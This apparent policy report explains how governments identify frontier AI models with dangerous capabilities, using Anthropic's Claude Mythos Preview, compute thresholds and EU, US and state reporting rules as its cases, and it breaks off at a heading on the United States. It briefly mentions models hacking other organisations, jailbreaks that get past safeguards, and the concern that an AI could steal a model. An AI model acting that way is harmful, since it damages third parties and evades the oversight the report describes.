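# How governments identify new AI models with highly consequential capabilities

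## What governments are looking for and why it is hard to see

Several governments try to learn as early as they can when a new artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something with large consequences for public safety, such as break into computer networks on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. They depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting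 to it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing flaws before other developers built a similar model.

### Who knew beforehand

The public and some US officials both learned of all this from Anthropic, though the officials learned earlier. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had confirmed the model's existence after an accidental data leak. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned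 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about the security of AI models, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). These accounts don't give the date of the first briefing, but it must have happened by the end of March.

Knowledge of the model was patchy within the US government. Anthropic said it had briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend banks, power plants and other infrastructure against cyberattack. By April 21, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI later in 2026), was reportedly testing the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, was using it, but CISA still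 had no access.

The British government very probably knew too. The system card, a technical report that Anthropic issued with the model, lists unnamed "government organizations" among the outside testers. It also describes one tester's simulated attack on a corporate network, which no earlier model had completed, and a second simulation, of industrial control systems, which Mythos Preview failed. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the same pair of results from its own two simulations. It published them within six days of the announcement, as Tech Policy Press noted. UK AISI later called the work "pre-deployment testing", but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic held the model back from general release, so the phrase could also describe testing done after the announcement.

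There is no sign that any other government had tested the model by then. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, described UK AISI as the only non-American body with access to the model to judge its safety. Two EU bodies had an obvious interest in it: the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In April, The Decoder reported that ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic, and that outsiders could not tell whether the AI Office had seen the model. ENISA had to wait months for access. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but could not run its own tests.

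### The basic terms

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability of its time. Governments look for high-consequence capabilities in such models, which are abilities that could cause or enable large-scale harm. Officials focus mostly on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research, which could help produce a more dangerous model. One concern is that people could use a model to do harmful things they lack the expertise to do themselves. For example, Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and they had a working method by morning.

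Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it usually does or what its developer allows. These differ because of safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and account checks that keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. When vetted partners used Mythos Preview for security work, Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of cyber misuse but did not block them. It planned to block many of the same requests in models for general release. Blocking requests does not remove the ability, and a user can still reach it with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Safeguards offer much less protection with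 an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers also use models inside the company, often before or without a public release, which is called internal deployment.

### Why the abilities are hard to see

A model can develop a dangerous ability that nobody designed into it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The researchers gave models known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and asked for working exploits, meaning attacks that take control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left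 out the browser's outer defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, though Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so an official who read that would have had little reason to expect such an abrupt jump.

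Extrapolating from earlier models helps up to a point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Two models are too few to show whether the trend has changed.

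The developer sees the signs first, sometimes during training. Early signs worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at the company, before giving staff an early version of the model on February 24. Staff used it for six weeks before the announcement. According to Lawfare's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, more than three months went by before the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, and it withdrew Fable 5 within days when the Commerce Department imposed export controls. During a period like that, the company can use the model to write software and assist research, and thieves can try to steal it, while outsiders may not know that it exists.

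Some of what a developer knows about its model is also hard to convey to a government. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research to the degree its policy treats as dangerous, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The main reason for the conclusion was that its own staff used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing a senior researcher. The company conceded that such a judgement is hard to make clear to others. It was even less sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon, and it applied strong safeguards without resolving the question. An agency with a few weeks of limited access will struggle to settle questions that the developer could not settle with full access.

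Test results also depend on the version of the model and on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model completed a 32-step corporate network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A person would take an estimated 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit. An agency with less money would probably have set a lower limit and reported a less capable model. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed AISI's industrial simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

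Tests can also overstate what a model can do. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended system.

Finding out late is a problem because a trained model is hard to take back. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. The parameters of the leading open models fit into about a terabyte, and once copies may exist, no state can easily verify that all of them are gone. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of prohibiting large training runs. Even those who reject that position can accept that a warning is most useful before the model leaves the developer, when outsiders know least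 about it.

### The case for public monitoring

The argument that governments should gather this information themselves predates the current generation of models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that AI kept catching governments off guard because officials lacked detailed and timely information. They considered the usual remedy, convening experts, too slow and ad hoc. Their examples were problems of the time, such as facial recognition and faked video. They wanted governments to track AI somewhat as they track inflation or road traffic, by choosing quantities that matter and measuring them repeatedly so that changes show up.

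Some of those quantities concern whether systems already in use are biased, how well they hold up in new conditions, and whether someone could use them to cause harm. The precedent was a 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in performance between demographic groups. To anticipate future developments, Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking research publications, scores on standard tests, and inputs such as data, money and computing power. They noted that a language model's potential for benefit and harm is directly related to the computing power that goes into it, so tracking where large amounts of computing power go could give early warning of who is likely to build a highly capable system. They also proposed studying particular fields closely, including AI that can attack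 or defend software by itself.

Governments have reason not to rely on developers' own information, partly because developers have commercial motives. Whittlestone and Clark expected that, if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests and would release technology whose harms fell on other people. They also thought that doing the work inside government would train officials to understand the technology and direct the measuring at policy questions. Without this work, they predicted, the information gap would widen and releases would surprise policymakers, who would then make hurried, imprecise laws. The June 2026 order seems to fit that last prediction well, since sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) saw it as a hastily deployed "blunt instrument".

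However, the proposal would not have let governments test Mythos Preview, because ordinary customers could not buy it. Whittlestone and Clark envisaged governments examining what any customer could buy, and they said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. They did allow for confidential exchanges with industry about emerging security threats. Such a programme could have tracked computing power and the scores of earlier models into March 2026. A government needs either legal powers or the developer's consent to examine a model that ordinary customers cannot buy.

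### The case for leaving it to developers

One could argue that developers and markets judge these capabilities better than officials do, and the Mythos episode lends support to this view. Anthropic found the ability, restricted the model although its own safety policy did not require this, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the repair effort. CISA, meanwhile, had lost more than a third of its workforce. A developer has the parameters, the training records and a staff who use the model all day, and customers try a model on far more tasks than any agency could devise. Official review also takes time. Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. If they are right, every week of review delays the repair of flaws that the model could have found.

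This argument is hard to dispute on who has the better information, but it is much weaker on incentives. Most victims of a cyberattack are not the developer's customers, so the market only partly punishes a careless release. A developer can also gain from exaggeration. Fortune (2026) reported that some industry experts wondered whether the Mythos warnings were a marketing ploy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the warnings to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a text generator whose successors were soon received enthusiastically. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, raised the same suspicion but then advised people to take the cyber claim seriously.

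UK AISI's tests did more than this commentary to answer the suspicion, since the institute had no product to sell. The tests confirmed that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but they did not check the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found. UK AISI also needed Anthropic's permission to run them. In September 2026, the company left the institute out of its pre-release tests of a later model, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

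### The work in order

A government that wants to know more than developers volunteer must first decide which models deserve attention. It usually sets a measurable trigger for reporting or testing, such as an amount of training compute. EU law calls the models it singles out "models with systemic risk". The United States uses the term "covered frontier models" for those past a classified threshold of cyber capability. A government must then find out that such a model exists, either from the developer's report or, if the developer doesn't report it, in some other way.

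A government then needs access to the model. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview before release, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Once the model has been tested, someone has to decide whether the results cross a capability threshold (a stated level of ability at which the government treats a model as consequential) and what to do if they do. The work continues after release because developers update their models, users discover jailbreaks, and open-weight and foreign models appear whether or not anyone has agreed to an inspection. Each step takes money, computing power and specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

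## Choosing which models to examine: computing power, measured ability and company size

No government can test every new model. By May 2025, developers had published at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Officials therefore need a criterion for choosing which models to examine. It must be easy to check early, preferably before training starts, because otherwise officials may hear of a model only after its developer has used it for weeks.

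California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, includes similar requirements. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The law directs the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Training compute meets all of these criteria fairly well, and most legal triggers start from it.

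### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute in two ways, both of them before training begins. One way starts from the size of the model and its training data. For every token the model reads, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error in the model's prediction, so that it can adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of six:

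training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and for those only the parameters in use count.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is often below half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations at peak speed, but only about 7.5 × 10^19 at a more realistic 40% utilisation.

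Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, by the first formula. A developer with 20,000 A100s at 40% utilisation would need about 167 days to do that much arithmetic, by the second. Epoch AI estimates that a similar real model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials can also use the two formulas to roughly check a developer's declarations, since the total calculated from the model size and dataset should match the total calculated from the chips and time.

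### The lines in law

The example model is well above both European thresholds but only about a third of the way to the others. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

| Jurisdiction and category | Compute line (FLOP) | Other conditions | Example model (3.6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Generates text, speech, images or video | Above |
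| EU, model with systemic risk | 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest it | Above |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 | Heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Below |
| New York, frontier model (from January 1, 2027) | 10^26 | Same revenue test | Below |
| South Korea, large-scale advanced AI | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights | Below |

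The European Commission set the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models in non-binding guidelines of July 2025. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss explains that this threshold is only indicative, and that a model with a narrow use, such as sharpening images, does not count as general-purpose however much compute it took. The 10^25 threshold comes from Article 51 of the AI Act and has more force. A model above it counts as having systemic risk unless its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, shows otherwise. The provider should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins and must notify the Commission if the model will cross the threshold. Under Article 52, the provider can then argue that its model is an exception, and may offer actual or forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The burden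 of proof is on the provider, and safeguards alone are not enough to exempt a model.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, equal to training on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). So hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model will meet this test, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

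Below 10^25, the Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As adopted in 2024, the annex covers:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
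- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission can presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

These criteria allow the Commission to cover a small model with an unusual skill, such as designing biological sequences. But someone has to notice the model first, because there is no clear numerical threshold at which its provider must come forward. Officials also need ways to measure most of the criteria. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on compute thresholds, the categorising of general-purpose models, changes in behaviour that turn a modified model into a new one, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks, and reach. The work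 informed the July guidelines, but the numerical tests that Paul, Weiss reports from those guidelines are all amounts of compute.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the present federal category depends on cyber capability instead. California still uses the threshold and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, so a model can cross it after its main training run. If that run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later training made up 15% of the total, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

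New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, and defined large developers by their spending on compute. In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced these criteria with California's compute threshold and revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

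South Korea's rules took effect on January 22, 2026. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, lists the criteria as compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its criteria. However, Epoch AI had estimated the compute for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold. Either the government did not accept outside estimates or the other criteria excluded the model.

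The choice between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 also determines which countries have a developer to supervise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) finds that, by outside estimates, neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had reached California's threshold by July 2026. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold.

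### How many models cross each line

More models exceed a fixed computing threshold every year because developers keep buying more and faster chips. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above several thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the total computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share between large and small models based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models above each threshold, with 90% ranges in brackets.

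| Line (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The 90% ranges also contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had fitted their method to data that included those years, so this was a fairly easy test. Epoch AI provides better support because it used a different method and got a similar result, forecasting about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 forecast ranges widely, from 61 models in its conservative scenario to 528 in its aggressive one. Both forecasts cover only notable models, such as those that many people use, so the real totals are probably higher. However, some of these models will never be on sale in Europe or the United States.

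If the forecasts are roughly right, the European computing threshold now covers several dozen models, many of which are no longer worth inspecting. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is above the threshold.

One remedy is a threshold that rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing around a number that steady. However, a moving threshold suits some dangers badly. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon might no longer be covered once a competitor trains a much bigger one, even though it would be just as dangerous. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance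 whether the rule covers them, since that depends on how much compute their competitors have used.

### Is compute a good guide to danger?

Heim and Koessler make the main case for using compute to choose which models to examine. Compute is loosely related to ability through scaling laws. As training compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way, and fewer errors usually go with more ability. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning its trade secrets. And because compute costs money, the threshold spares small developers.

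They propose using compute as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Regulators would use it to decide where to look and to require companies to investigate their own models. Capability evaluations would then determine which precautions a model needs. They accept that other measures would track risk better, including "effective compute", which adjusts for improvements in algorithms, but these are much harder to obtain. Evaluations come too late to be the first filter because they require a model to test.

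Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. No policy that adopted a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations came with a justification for the number, and the link between compute and ability keeps changing as developers find better data and training methods. As evidence, Hooker lists small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

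The example is a good one, although parameter counts exaggerate the gap. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained its small model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the six-operations formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Compute still clearly ranks the two models in the wrong order, even though they came out less than a year apart. The comparison makes it more plausible that a dangerous model could fall below a legal threshold, but it doesn't show this happening, since both models are well below 10^25 operations.

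Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts to each year's releases, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. Heim and Koessler reply that the essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They have a point when thresholds only decide which models to examine, because examining some harmless models wastes effort but does little damage. Missing a capable model matters more, and developers have several ways to make one without much training compute.

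### How a capable model can stay below the line

One of them is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher and still fall under 10^25 FLOP. The law firm doubts that this would exempt a developer from the EU rules, because the Act also allows officials to identify high-impact capabilities through "indicators and benchmarks". New York's original act automatically covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the March 2026 amendments deleted that clause. A student model trained by a different company is now outside the state's definition unless it passes 10^26 FLOP itself.

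Reinforcement learning creates a different problem for compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained this way to reason through a problem before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI thinks it probably used fewer than 10^25. If so, o1-mini was below every threshold for high-risk models now in law.

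The new methods also make compute harder to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main run on a huge body of text, because later training usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers thought later training took 10% to 20% of the total and expected that share to grow. California and the EU count later training, which now looks like the better choice. But someone then has to decide what belongs in the count, such as the compute used when models write training data for other models, or when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. A future model might also keep learning after release, so that every use would add to the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators can answer such questions in many different ways, and a developer near the threshold will prefer an answer that keeps it below.

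Thresholds based on training computing also miss the computing a model uses after training. Reasoning models usually do better when they can spend more computing on a question, as Mythos Preview did in the UK institute's test. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could therefore match models above it, though a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computing might not be able to use most of it without much more research. A threshold that counted this computing would have to depend on how each customer uses the model, which nobody can know before release. The paper considers adding a second, lower threshold beside the 10^26 one, but still regards computing at the time of use as a big challenge for the whole approach.

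Abilities also get cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These are the costs of running a model, not training one, so they don't show how fast regulators should lower a training threshold. But they suggest that an ability found only in the most expensive models one year may soon afterwards appear in cheap ones, which could well be below the threshold.

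Heim and Koessler think it is not obvious that governments should keep lowering their computing-power thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them. But cheaper chips bring more and smaller developers over any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it, and it should also rise if experience shows that the models just above it are harmless. A single threshold cannot both catch capable models trained with less computing power and leave out small developers and harmless models, which is a reason to use another criterion alongside it.

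### Measured ability

Governments can supplement compute thresholds by measuring what a model can do and acting on the result. A capability trigger can identify a distilled model or a small reasoning model that a compute threshold would miss, and it excludes a large model that performs poorly. Its major weakness is that it works only after someone has trained and tested the model, and the developer may be using it internally by then.

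Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more serious objection that developers have a reason not to run a test, or not to look very hard, if a bad result would bring them under regulation. Governments could then know less than before. Ball and Ramakrishnan also thought in 2025 that the dangerous properties were too poorly understood to write into a trigger for regulation. This is still largely true of biological weapons, where Anthropic could not determine how much help Mythos Preview would give, but less true of cyberattack, where testers can now count working exploits and completed network simulations.

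Benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Developers can train a model on material that resembles the test, and an agency may then spend its time on a model that is less capable than its score suggests. A low score may mean only that the testers put too little work into elicitation, or that no test covers the ability in question.

### Forecasts before training ends

Forecasting could in principle let regulators prepare for a model before it exists. When ability came mainly from pre-training, regulators could track purchases of chips and data and use scaling laws to predict roughly how good the next model would be, as Caputo (2025) describes. Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending, which would leave regulators with much less information for their forecasts.

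Even in the best years, the forecasts were about general performance. Governments most want to know about specific abilities, but Hooker's review finds that attempts to predict which of these would appear at which scale have a poor record. For example, a government relying on the UK institute's trends for cyber tasks would have prepared for weaker models than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Forecasts can also raise false alarms when an expensive training run produces a weaker model than expected.

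The EU already makes limited use of forecasts. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute may submit predicted benchmark scores to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider benefits from predicting low scores, so the AI Office has good reason to compare the predictions with the finished model's scores.

### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer than the model. They suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, though the figure is only an illustration. They expect five to ten US firms to be at the frontier. The list of companies able to spend this much changes more slowly than the models, which change every few months. Legislators without technical training can also follow the list.

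Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same once it has left the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight. Some of the risks Ball and Ramakrishnan list, such as a thief stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging internal systems, have little to do with any single model. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though each is below the compute threshold.

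This approach also avoids having to define a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it is training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. This would have covered Anthropic during the weeks when it used Mythos internally, regardless of the model's training compute.

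A company could try to escape supervision by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that this would be easy to spot with so few firms involved. They admit that they lack "any very good answer" for dangerous models from companies that spend much less. If weapons-related abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, supervising the biggest spenders will not be enough. This was a worry about the future when they wrote, but falling costs and distillation have made it more pressing.

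California and New York measure company size by revenue, which is easy to check in a company's accounts but is weak evidence about its models. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet would be exempt from the heavier duties, while a large firm with one mediocre model trained using more than 10^26 operations would have to meet all of them. A spending test would cover the laboratory, but it would also cover a company that spends heavily on models that don't work. It would also require a definition of AI research spending, which would raise some of the same arguments over what to count.

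A company test also doesn't identify which models to examine. An agency that supervises ten developers still needs some measure of the models themselves to decide which of their many models and versions to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed designs, in which one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under supervision, and California's law already partly follows this approach. Mixed designs work best for large developers that officials already know about. If a small developer's distilled model falls below every compute threshold, the only trigger described here that would work is a measurement of the model's ability, and someone would first have to think of testing it.

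## Requiring developers to report

Once a government has chosen a trigger, the easiest way to find out which models meet it is to require developers to report them. The law must settle who reports, when, what the report contains, who reads it, and how anyone would detect a false report.

The timing of a reporting duty affects what developers can report and how much warning officials get. Before training, a developer can report how much computing power it plans to use and how it will protect the model from theft, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. After training, the developer can report test results. A duty to report when staff start using the model gives officials some warning, but a duty to report at release may give them none. With Claude Mythos Preview, a duty tied to the announcement would have left officials six weeks behind Anthropic's own staff, and one tied to general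 release would not have applied.

A report also helps only if it reaches people who can act on it. Anthropic's briefing to CISA, for example, did not give the agency access to Mythos Preview.

### The European Union

The EU requires its first report very early. Under Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the legal test for high-impact capabilities, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold meets the test. A company that books 20,000 chips for five months knows the size of the run beforehand, so its notice should be due within two weeks of the start of training at the latest. For the 400-billion-parameter example model in the previous section, which takes 167 days to train, that is about five months before the model is finished. If the provider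 noticed only when the model crossed the threshold, about 46 days into training, it would have until about day 60.

The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test, which for most models means an estimate of compute. From this the AI Office learns that a large model is coming, but very little about what the model will do. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, but only after learning of it some other way.

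Information about abilities comes later, through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes its steps. A signatory first writes a framework setting out tiers of risk and the criteria for accepting them. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It then tests the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and estimates how likely and how severe the possible harms are. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it has to hold the model back, add safeguards and assess the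 risk again.

The signatory describes all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which covers the model, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code allows a company acting in good faith to send the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first. So officials may not see the full evidence until three weeks after customers have started using the model. This arrangement is weak for catching a surprising ability before release, but good for checking afterwards whether the company followed its own rules.

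Under Article 91, the Commission can also demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its purpose, its deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company stays fully responsible for their answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

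The AI Office could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026. Before then, it held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes these as its first tool of choice. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24, and that the document was more complicated than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing their models and reporting incidents.

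Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The questions she described are more about precautions than capabilities. That makes sense for a regulator checking compliance, but it means the AI Office depends on model reports to learn what a model can do.

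If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. Fines for breaching the general-purpose rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). By early December 2026, the Commission had not yet fined any company under these rules. It had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests in October about incidents in which their models hacked other organisations, and was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

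### The United States

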